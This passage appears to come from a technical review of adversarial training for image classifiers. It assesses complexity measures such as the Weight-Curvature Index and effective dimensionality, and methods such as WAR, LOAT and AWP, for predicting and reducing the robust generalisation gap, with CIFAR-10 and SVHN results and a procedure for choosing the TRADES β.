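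Partly random labels would give a more gradual test. Dong and colleagues found that the generalisation gap grew steadily with the share of random labels until training stopped converging. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) tests a flatness measure this way, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% random labels. Noisier labels led to sharper minima and a stronger correlation with the generalisation gap. This agrees with the better result for flatness under attack, but the 2026 paper did not use the robust gap. Flatness measures correlated only weakly with the robust gap in Kim and colleagues' grid.

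*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds an output head that learns to predict random labels, and uses the head's accuracy to estimate complexity, similar in spirit to Rademacher complexity. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, dropout, weight decay and label smoothing all lowered this accuracy. The measure would need care under adversarial training, because the gradients of PGD training at λ = 1 can prevent the network from fitting random labels. Low accuracy would then be weak evidence of low capacity.

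*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) proves that memorising data robustly takes more parameters as the ratio of the attack radius to the distance between differently labelled points grows. However, its upper and lower bounds match only when this ratio is below 1/(5n√d), or about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for CIFAR-10, so they can't be used to estimate how wide a Wide ResNet has to be.

### The Weight-Curvature Index

If flatness holds up better than the norms, we might get a better measure by combining the two. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, proposed the Weight-Curvature Index (WCI) for this purpose. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and its trace is their sum. With H_k for the part of the Hessian that belongs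 to layer k, computed on attacked training images, the index is

WCI = Σ √( ‖W_k‖_F² · Tr(H_k) ),

where the sum runs over the layers.

The formula comes from a PAC-Bayesian bound. For one layer with added noise of variance v, the part of the bound that matters is

½ · v · Tr(H_k) + ‖W_k‖_F² / (2cv),

where c is a positive constant. The first term is the average rise in the training loss caused by the noise, assuming that the loss is roughly quadratic near the trained weights. The second is the cost of moving away from a prior, a distribution of weights that we fix before training. Here the prior is centred on zero and has the same variance v.

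More noise increases the first term and reduces the second. The best compromise is v = ‖W_k‖_F / √(c · Tr(H_k)), for which the two terms are equal and add up to ‖W_k‖_F · √(Tr(H_k)/c). For example, a layer with a Frobenius norm of 2 and a trace of 9 has a best v of 2/3 when c = 1. Both terms are then 3, and their sum is 6, the layer's contribution to the index. (Strictly, this v depends on the trained network, which a prior may not. Preparing a list of priors with different variances in advance fixes the problem at a small cost.)

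Including the curvature also makes the index, unlike the norm products, independent of the scale of the weights before a batch normalisation layer. Multiplying these weights by 10 divides the curvature with respect to them by 100, so in the example the norm becomes 20, the trace becomes 0.09, and the contribution is still 20 · 0.3 = 6. Rescaling a single ReLU unit can still change the index, because the formula adds up the norms and the curvatures of a layer's units separately before multiplying the two totals.

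*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace, so eigenvalues of 10 and −9 give the same trace as 1 and 0. With batch normalisation or smooth activations, the trace can even be negative, which would leave the index undefined. The paper instead uses the root mean square of the Hessian's diagonal entries. This measure can also miss curvature, since the matrix [ 0 5 ; 5 0 ] has eigenvalues of 5 and −5 but only zeros on its diagonal.

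### Does the index follow the robust gap?

Xu and Zhang plotted the index over 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also plotted it for several regularisation methods, and they argue that it captures robust generalisation. But they used a single architecture and gave no correlation coefficient. During robust overfitting the gap grows as training continues, so any quantity that rises with time, including the epoch number, will appear to follow it. Comparing many finished networks would be a much better test than following a few over many epochs. In their timings, monitoring the index also increased training time on CIFAR-10 from 108 to 699 seconds.

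These experiments varied neither width nor the trade-off factor. We can make a rough prediction for width from the results of Karakida and colleagues on random weights. The average eigenvalue shrinks as 1/h while the number of weights grows as h², so the trace should grow in proportion to h. The squared Frobenius norm also grows in proportion to h, so the index of an untrained network should roughly double when its width doubles. Training could change this, but at initialisation the index has the same problem with width as norms do.

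In a revised version of the paper, Xu and Zhang estimated the terms of the bound separately instead of relying on one index. They tracked up to 20 of the largest Hessian eigenvalues in an 18-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-10, the top eigenvalues rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, after the first cut in the learning rate, while robust test error increased. A high learning rate prevents the eigenvalues from growing this large because training becomes unstable in very curved regions. With momentum of 0.9, the largest stable eigenvalue is 3.8 divided by the learning rate, or 38 at a rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01.

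This is a plausible account of why robust overfitting starts when it does, but curvature may matter less than the account suggests. Write μ for the eigenvalue in one direction, η for the learning rate and g for the variance of the gradient noise. Under their assumptions, once training has settled at a given learning rate, the product μ · v in the bound is

ηg / [ 0.1 · (2 − ημ/1.9) ].

The eigenvalue appears only in the denominator. With η = 0.01, increasing μ from 20 to 80 raises the product by only 20%, while doubling g doubles it. Xu and Zhang found that the gradient noise roughly doubled over the same 50 epochs, so the noise could account for most of the increase unless the curvature was near its stable limit. They also compare this term with robust test error instead of the robust gap.

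The revised experiments include several attack radii and TRADES, but do not test a range of widths or β values. For small ℓ2 attacks, the theory tentatively suggests that doubling λ should affect the curvature of the training loss much as doubling ε does. Such an attack adds about ε times the length of the input gradient to the loss, so weighting the attack by λ adds about λε times that length. The argument is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, which Xu and Zhang used in their main experiments, because the extra curvature term in their proof is then non-zero only for input values whose gradient is exactly zero, and these are probably rare.

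### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality also uses the eigenvalues of the Hessian, but it counts the directions with high curvature instead of adding up the curvatures. With eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and a positive constant z, it is

N = Σ μ_i / (μ_i + z).

An eigenvalue much larger than z adds nearly 1 to the count, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. For a network with three weights and eigenvalues of 9, 1 and 0.1, setting z = 1 gives terms of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09, so N ≈ 1.49, which means the data determine only about one and a half of the three directions.

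Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, computed N for about 50 networks from standard families on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They then attacked the networks with PGD, AutoAttack and random noise. In general, networks with a lower N kept more of their accuracy.

In most families, larger networks had a lower N, whereas the Frobenius product increases with size. This trend includes changes in width, because two of these families, ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2, have versions with different width multipliers. But larger networks also tended to be more robust within a family, so size alone could produce the correlation between N and robustness. The most informative families are therefore those in which N did not fall with size, ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on CIFAR. Khachaturov and Mullins suggest that robustness still followed N in these families, but they also list them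 as the main exceptions to the general trend under AutoAttack.

In a separate experiment, Khachaturov and Mullins adversarially trained ResNet18 and two sizes of Wide ResNet. They combined four training methods with ordinary optimisation, adversarial weight perturbation, or weight perturbation and extra data. This allows at most 36 networks, 12 per architecture, and they removed some outliers. Weight perturbation reduced N by 19% to 24% on average, and weight perturbation with extra data reduced it by 29% to 31%. Within each architecture, a linear fit to N explained at least 73% of the variation in robustness, and a drop of 10 in N went with a gain in robustness of about 5.5 percentage points.

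That is a strong relationship for so few networks, but the difference between normal and adversarial training could produce much of the fit by itself, because normally trained networks nearly always had the highest N and should have almost no robustness. TRADES was one of the four methods, but Khachaturov and Mullins do not report a range of β.

### Relative accuracy is a different target

Robustness in these results is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, both on test images, which gives the share of correct predictions that remain correct under attack. We can't calculate the robust gap from this ratio without the robust training accuracy.

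The score can also rise when a network gets worse. In Wu and colleagues' grid of widths and β values, raising β from 9 to 21 at width 1 lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but the ratio rose from 65.1% to 67.1%. Choosing a network by a measure that predicts this ratio could therefore lead to lower clean and robust accuracy.

Effective dimensionality has two further practical problems. Khachaturov and Mullins compute the Hessian on test data, so anyone using their method needs labelled images that were not in the training set, and could more simply use those images to attack the network and measure its robust accuracy directly. The measure also depends on the scale of the weights. If all three weights in the example come before batch normalisation, multiplying them by 10 divides every eigenvalue by 100 and reduces N from 1.49 to 0.09 without changing any output. Weight decay, which shrinks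 the weights, could similarly raise N.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of either the Weight-Curvature Index or effective dimensionality against the robust gap in 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent result, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class, and finds that it falls as robust accuracy rises across ImageNet models from RobustBench. The effective dimensionality result also links lower dimension with greater robustness, but it concerns the space of weights rather than images, so a network could have a low value of one and a high value of the other.

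## Using a measure to set or change the training

A measure that predicts the robust generalisation gap can still be a bad target for training. If we add a norm to the training loss, the optimiser may lower the norm without changing the network's behaviour, for example by shrinking the weights before a batch normalisation layer. We therefore cannot predict the effect of this penalty from the correlation between the norm and the gap in networks trained without it.

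The fairest test of a change in training is the network's accuracy on new images, both clean and under a strong attack. A smaller robust generalisation gap doesn't necessarily mean a better network, since one that gives every image the same label has no gap.

### Adjusting β during training

The width-by-β grid suggests that wider networks need a larger β, but searching for the best value on a wide network takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues therefore developed Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), which adjusts β during training. It uses the ratio of the clean loss to the robustness penalty on the training images rather than a complexity measure.

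The first step is to tune β by hand on a thin network and record this ratio, ζ, once training has converged. With a widening factor of 0.5, the best β was 6 and ζ was 30. Training of the wide network then starts at β = 0, with an update at every step:

β ← max( β + 0.1 · (ζ − clean loss / penalty), 0 ).

Suppose the clean loss is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.025. The ratio is 24, which is 6 below the target of 30, so β rises by 0.6. If the ratio were 36, β would fall by 0.6. β stops drifting only when the ratio averages about 30. At the same β, a wider network has a lower clean loss and a larger penalty, so its ratio is too low and the rule raises β.

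The published algorithm calculates the ratio for each image separately, so one image could reset β to zero in a single update. This would happen, for example, with a clean loss of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.0001, which give a ratio of 3,000. It is safer to average both losses over the batch before calculating the ratio.

The next table compares WAR with keeping β at 6 and with trying six values of β by hand. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and the GPU hours for the first and last methods include 18 hours of tuning on the thin network.

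| Network | Method | Final β | Robust accuracy (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | β = 6 | 6 | 47.81 | 30 |
| WRN-34-1 | Manual search | 9 | 48.01 | 72 |
| WRN-34-1 | WAR | 9.12 | 48.06 | 30 |
| WRN-34-5 | β = 6 | 6 | 54.45 | 38 |
| WRN-34-5 | Manual search | 12 | 55.61 | 120 |
| WRN-34-5 | WAR | 14.37 | 55.62 | 38 |
| WRN-34-10 | β = 6 | 6 | 54.18 | 50 |
| WRN-34-10 | Manual search | 18 | 56.43 | 192 |
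| WRN-34-10 | WAR | 16.43 | 56.46 | 50 |

WAR matched the manual search at every width and took about a quarter of the time on the widest network. Its 0.03-point lead on that network is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the benefit is the time saved.

This test of the rule is fairly easy to pass because the accuracy curves are flat near their peaks. At width 10, every β from 12 to 21 gave a robust accuracy within half a point of the best, so a crude rule such as doubling the narrow network's β would have done nearly as well. The experiments also used only one architecture and one dataset.

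WAR changes the course of training as well as the final β. An untrained network with ten classes has a clean loss of about 2.3, so β stays at zero until the penalty exceeds about 2.3/30, or 0.08. The network therefore starts with nearly normal training. To separate these two effects, we would need to train another network with β fixed at 16.43 from the start.

There is also no theoretical reason for the best ratio to be the same at every width. If a wide network fits its clean training images almost perfectly, the clean loss approaches zero and the ratio falls, so the rule could keep raising β after this stops helping. Wu and colleagues' learning-rate schedule, which limits overfitting, probably reduces this problem.

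Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-10 reached 54.73% accuracy with WAR, against 53.08% for the published TRADES network. Some of this difference may come from the learning-rate schedule. The TRADES network also used a slightly smaller radius, 0.031 instead of 8/255, according to RobustBench. With 500,000 additional unlabelled images, WAR reached 60.02% on WRN-28-10, compared with 59.53% for an earlier method that used the same images. Doubling the width to WRN-28-20 raised WAR's accuracy to 61.84%.

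### Penalising the logit gap

Yin and Ruan use their logit-gap ratio, Γ_ce, more directly. Their method, Logit-Oriented Adversarial Training (LOAT), adds a term to the loss at the beginning and end of training. The term uses G_C and G_M, the average logit gaps of correctly classified and misclassified images. LOAT penalises G_C − G_M early in training to lower Γ_ce, and G_M − G_C late in training to raise it. The penalty is reversed because the correlation between Γ_ce and the clean-risk difference changes from positive to negative with longer training.

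The SLORE version uses only this penalty. LORE adds a second term that brings the outputs on clean and attacked images closer together. This term applies to misclassified images early in training and to correctly classified ones late in training. LOAT adds only a few seconds to epochs that take several minutes.

The timing of the penalties doesn't fit the evidence very well. In the main experiments, the early penalty lasts for one epoch, although Yin and Ruan measured the positive correlation after 10. The late penalty starts at epoch 85, 90 or 100 in runs of 100 or 110 epochs, but they measured the negative correlation at 1,000 epochs.

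The penalty also differs a good deal from the gap it is meant to control. Yin and Ruan replace the logits with probabilities and the largest difference with an average squared difference. For an image with true class y and K classes, this gives the average of (p_k − p_y)² over the wrong classes k. If m is the average probability of a wrong class, it equals

[ average of (p_k − m)² ] + (m − p_y)².

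LOAT keeps only the first term, which measures how unevenly the network spreads its probability over the wrong classes. It drops the second term, which is the only one that includes the true class's probability.

For a correctly classified image, LOAT's version can omit almost all of the full expression. If the true class has a probability of 0.91 and each of the nine other classes has 0.01, the full expression is 0.81 but LOAT's version is 0. For a misclassified image with 0.05 on the true class, 0.87 on one wrong class and 0.01 on each of the rest, the full expression is 0.076 and LOAT's version is 0.073. The penalty therefore acts mostly on misclassified images. Early in training it rewards confident mistakes, and later it discourages them, somewhat like label smoothing. Yin and Ruan do not report Γ_ce for the networks trained this way, so we don't know whether LOAT changed it as intended.

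They also tested each stage separately, and the results give another reason for caution. The next table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding SLORE to PGD adversarial training of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| First epoch only | +0.20 | −1.08 |
| Late stage only | −0.54 | +0.24 |
| Both | +0.22 | +1.56 |

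If the two stages' effects added up, using both would reduce robust accuracy by 0.84 points, but robust accuracy increased by 1.56 points. The stages may interact, or some of these changes may be random variation between runs. Yin and Ruan repeated each experiment three times but report no standard deviations.

### Clean accuracy against AutoAttack accuracy

Yin and Ruan also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a million additional images generated by a diffusion model. These experiments are the most informative on CIFAR-10 because they include AutoAttack. PreResNet18 is an 18-layer residual network, and the PGD attack had 40 steps.

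| Network | Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet18 | TRADES | 86.17 | 58.47 | 54.65 |
| PreResNet18 | TRADES + SLORE | 88.35 | 59.00 | 53.76 |
| PreResNet18 | TRADES + LORE | 88.46 | 59.00 | 53.87 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 88.87 | 63.16 | 59.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES + SLORE | 90.36 | 62.95 | 58.12 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES + LORE | 90.67 | 63.57 | 58.74 |
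| WRN-28-10 | MART | 88.83 | 62.91 | 57.08 |
| WRN-28-10 | MART + LORE | 90.18 | 66.03 | 58.07 |

With TRADES, LOAT raised clean accuracy by 1.5 to 2.3 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points. On PreResNet18, PGD accuracy rose while AutoAttack accuracy fell, so if PGD had been the only attack used, LOAT would have appeared to improve both clean and robust accuracy. With MART, LORE raised all three accuracies, but the gain under AutoAttack was less than half the 3.1-point gain under PGD.

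We can also trade robustness for clean accuracy by lowering β. Lowering it from 12 to 6 raised the clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues' WRN-34-10 by 1.3 points and reduced its robust accuracy under PGD by 1.8 points. LOAT's trade-off looks better, but the training data and attacks differ. Yin and Ruan kept β at 5 in these LOAT experiments, so they did not test whether plain TRADES with a smaller β would do as well.

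The results also changed with longer training. After 400 epochs on PreResNet18, SLORE reduced the clean accuracy of TRADES from 88.45% to 86.12%, although it had raised it with shorter training. LORE still raised clean accuracy, to 90.26%, but reduced AutoAttack accuracy from 58.21% to 56.51%.

LOAT does not necessarily reduce the clean generalisation gap, even when clean test accuracy improves. When Yin and Ruan added LORE to TRADES on a ResNet18 without the generated images, clean test accuracy rose from 82.23% to 82.51%, but clean training accuracy rose more, from 93.39% to 95.35%, so the gap widened from 11.16 to 12.84 percentage points. They do not report accuracy on attacked training images, so we can't calculate the robust gap.

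### When PGD and AutoAttack disagree

The results on SVHN are much more erratic. TRADES (S) is a later variant of TRADES.

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet18 | TRADES (S) | 96.20 | 66.64 | 41.38 |
| PreResNet18 | TRADES (S) + SLORE | 97.01 | 73.38 | 13.48 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 97.69 | 54.75 | 15.17 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES + SLORE | 95.67 | 67.01 | 49.25 |
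| WRN-28-10 | MART | 97.23 | 49.89 | 22.89 |
| WRN-28-10 | MART + LORE | 96.30 | 70.76 | 9.03 |

In the second row, PGD accuracy is almost 60 points higher than AutoAttack accuracy. A difference this large suggests gradient masking, where the network's gradients don't lead the attack to harmful changes that exist, so the network looks robust to PGD but is still easy to fool. Plain TRADES on WRN-28-10 also has a difference of about 40 points, so LOAT isn't the only cause, and SLORE reduces that difference to 18 points.

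*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) traces this problem to gradient masking. The paper finds that the problem occurs in only some training runs and is more likely with a small β, small batches, a high learning rate or many classes. A search for β based on PGD accuracy could therefore select a small value whose apparent robustness is false.

The simplest check is to run AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. A sample of 1,000 test images is enough to detect a serious problem. At that size, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points, so a difference of 60 points would be obvious.

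Comparing attacks of different lengths can also help show whether a measured robust accuracy is reliable. Seven PGD steps should normally lower accuracy at least as much as one. Yet Yin and Ruan's WRN-34-10, trained with MART on CIFAR-10, was 68.26% accurate against a one-step attack, 71.55% against seven steps and 58.34% against twenty. They did not run AutoAttack on this network, so its robust accuracy should be treated with caution.

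A more direct check is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which shows how close an attack has come to a point where following the gradient no longer helps. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is

ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩,

where g is the loss gradient at the attacked image x′. With ε = 0.1 and g = (3, −1), a perturbation of (0.1, −0.1) gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the attack has converged. A perturbation of (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, because the second pixel has moved the wrong way. The 2024 paper recommends adding Gaussian noise to the training images when this value exceeds a threshold. A value of zero doesn't prove that the attack found the worst image, however, since it may have reached only a local maximum or a flat region.

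AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.20% when the evaluation also includes adversarial images made for a related network. Evaluating training methods with unusual components also requires attacks designed for those components.

### Penalising weights and perturbing them

An ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights times a constant, has the clearest theoretical motivation. For a linear classifier, an ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training already favours a small ℓ1 norm. This pressure weakens once the margins are large, because the loss flattens, but a separate penalty continues to shrink the weights.

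Yin and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST. They trained linear classifiers on random samples of 1,000 images, with ten runs for each combination of attack radius and penalty strength. The robust gap shrank as the penalty increased. It also shrank for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the whole MNIST training set and tested with PGD.

These results support the theory's prediction about the gap but do not show that the penalty made the classifiers more robust on new images. The plots show only the gap, and a strong enough penalty would reduce it to zero by making all the weights zero. Very heavy weight decay removed the gap of a VGG network in much the same way. MNIST is also an easy test, because its robust gap is small to begin with.

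Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) proposed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. AWP temporarily changes the weights during training instead of adding a norm to the loss. After finding the attacked images for a batch, it moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss. It calculates the training gradient there, restores the original weights and then applies the update. This trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, which favours flat regions of the loss.

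AWP perturbs each layer's weights by at most a small fraction of that layer's norm, typically 0.5%. Making the weights ten times larger also makes the allowed perturbation ten times larger, so rescaling the weights doesn't reduce its effect. With a ten-step attack, the extra gradient calculation increases training computation by roughly 9%.

On RobustBench, a WRN-34-10 trained with AWP has 56.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about three points more than the published TRADES network. With additional real images, AWP reaches 60.04% on WRN-28-10, only half a point more than an earlier method without AWP. The benefit of AWP may be smaller with more data, but these networks also differ in other ways.

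Training with AWP still requires choosing β. Wu and colleagues found that raising β from 6 to 12 increased the PGD accuracy of a WRN-34-10 trained with AWP from 59.01% to 59.34% but reduced its clean accuracy from 84.82% to 81.20%. At β = 18, both were lower. The gain in PGD accuracy at β = 12 is so small that most people would probably prefer β = 6.

Wu, Xia and Wang based AWP on a correlation between flatness and the robust gap, whereas Kim and colleagues found only weak correlations for flatness measures in their much larger grid of networks. Both findings are compatible with AWP's success, because AWP changes only one part of the training, while the networks in the grid differ in architecture, data and training method, all of which can affect measured flatness for reasons unrelated to the gap. AWP may also help by making the attacked training images harder to fit, in which case flatness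 would be partly a side effect.

### What the leading recipes use

In April 2026, RobustBench had no entries from 2025 or 2026 for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ attacks. The leading entries on both lists dated from 2023 and 2024. The strongest CIFAR-10 entries that use a single adversarially trained network, without later modifications, were as follows.

| Network | Generated images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
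|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16 | 67.73 |

RaWRN is a Wide ResNet with a modified design. The best entry without additional or generated images, a WRN-34-20, scored 58.09%. The shallower and narrower WRN-28-10 scored almost ten points higher with 20 million generated images. More data has therefore made a much larger difference than WAR, LOAT or AWP.

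Width isn't the only thing that affects robustness. WRN-82-8 is half as wide as WRN-70-16 and has roughly 30% as many parameters, but it is more robust, probably because it was trained on six times as many generated images. WRN-82-8 and the other network trained on 300 million images come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws relating robustness to model size, dataset size and the quality of the generated images, and found that earlier leading methods had used more computation than their robustness required.

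*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises this work as showing that robust accuracy plateaus near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too. Low-quality generated images also limit the benefit of scaling.

On CIFAR-100, the leading RobustBench entry is a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images. It has 42.66% robust accuracy, compared with 39.18% for a WRN-28-10 trained with the same number of images.

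Neither list gives β, so the lists don't show whether the leading recipes raised it for wider networks. The code that Bartoldson (2024) released extends the code behind the WRN-70-16 entry, but the best β for one network and dataset may not be the best for the other. Generated images reduce overfitting, which could change both the best β and the loss ratio that WAR uses. Many researchers still work with much smaller networks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for ResNet18 and WRN-34-10.

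### Choosing β for a new width

The following procedure applies to TRADES. It assumes that the data, attack radius and learning-rate schedule stay the same when the width changes.

1. Hold out about 5,000 training images. Wu and colleagues compared β values by test accuracy, which makes the best result look slightly too good. With 5,000 images, the standard error of robust accuracy is about 0.7 points, so smaller differences between β values mean little.
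2. Train a narrow network at β = 3, 6, 9 and 12, and choose the best value by robust accuracy on the held-out images. Record its ratio of clean training loss to penalty, using averages over whole batches.
3. Train the wide network at the chosen β and at twice that value. If the larger value is clearly better, try three times the original. WAR is an alternative that needs only one run, but it is worth checking that β settles down instead of rising until the end.
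4. Save checkpoints throughout training, and compare the best one from each run as well as the last. Otherwise, a larger β may look better only because it delays robust overfitting.
5. Run AutoAttack on the best candidates. Reject any network whose accuracy falls much further below its PGD accuracy than it does for the others.
6. If two values of β give similar robust accuracy under AutoAttack, choose the smaller one, which usually has higher clean accuracy.

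After adding generated images or AWP, it is best to restart from the second step, because the old β and loss ratio may no longer be suitable.
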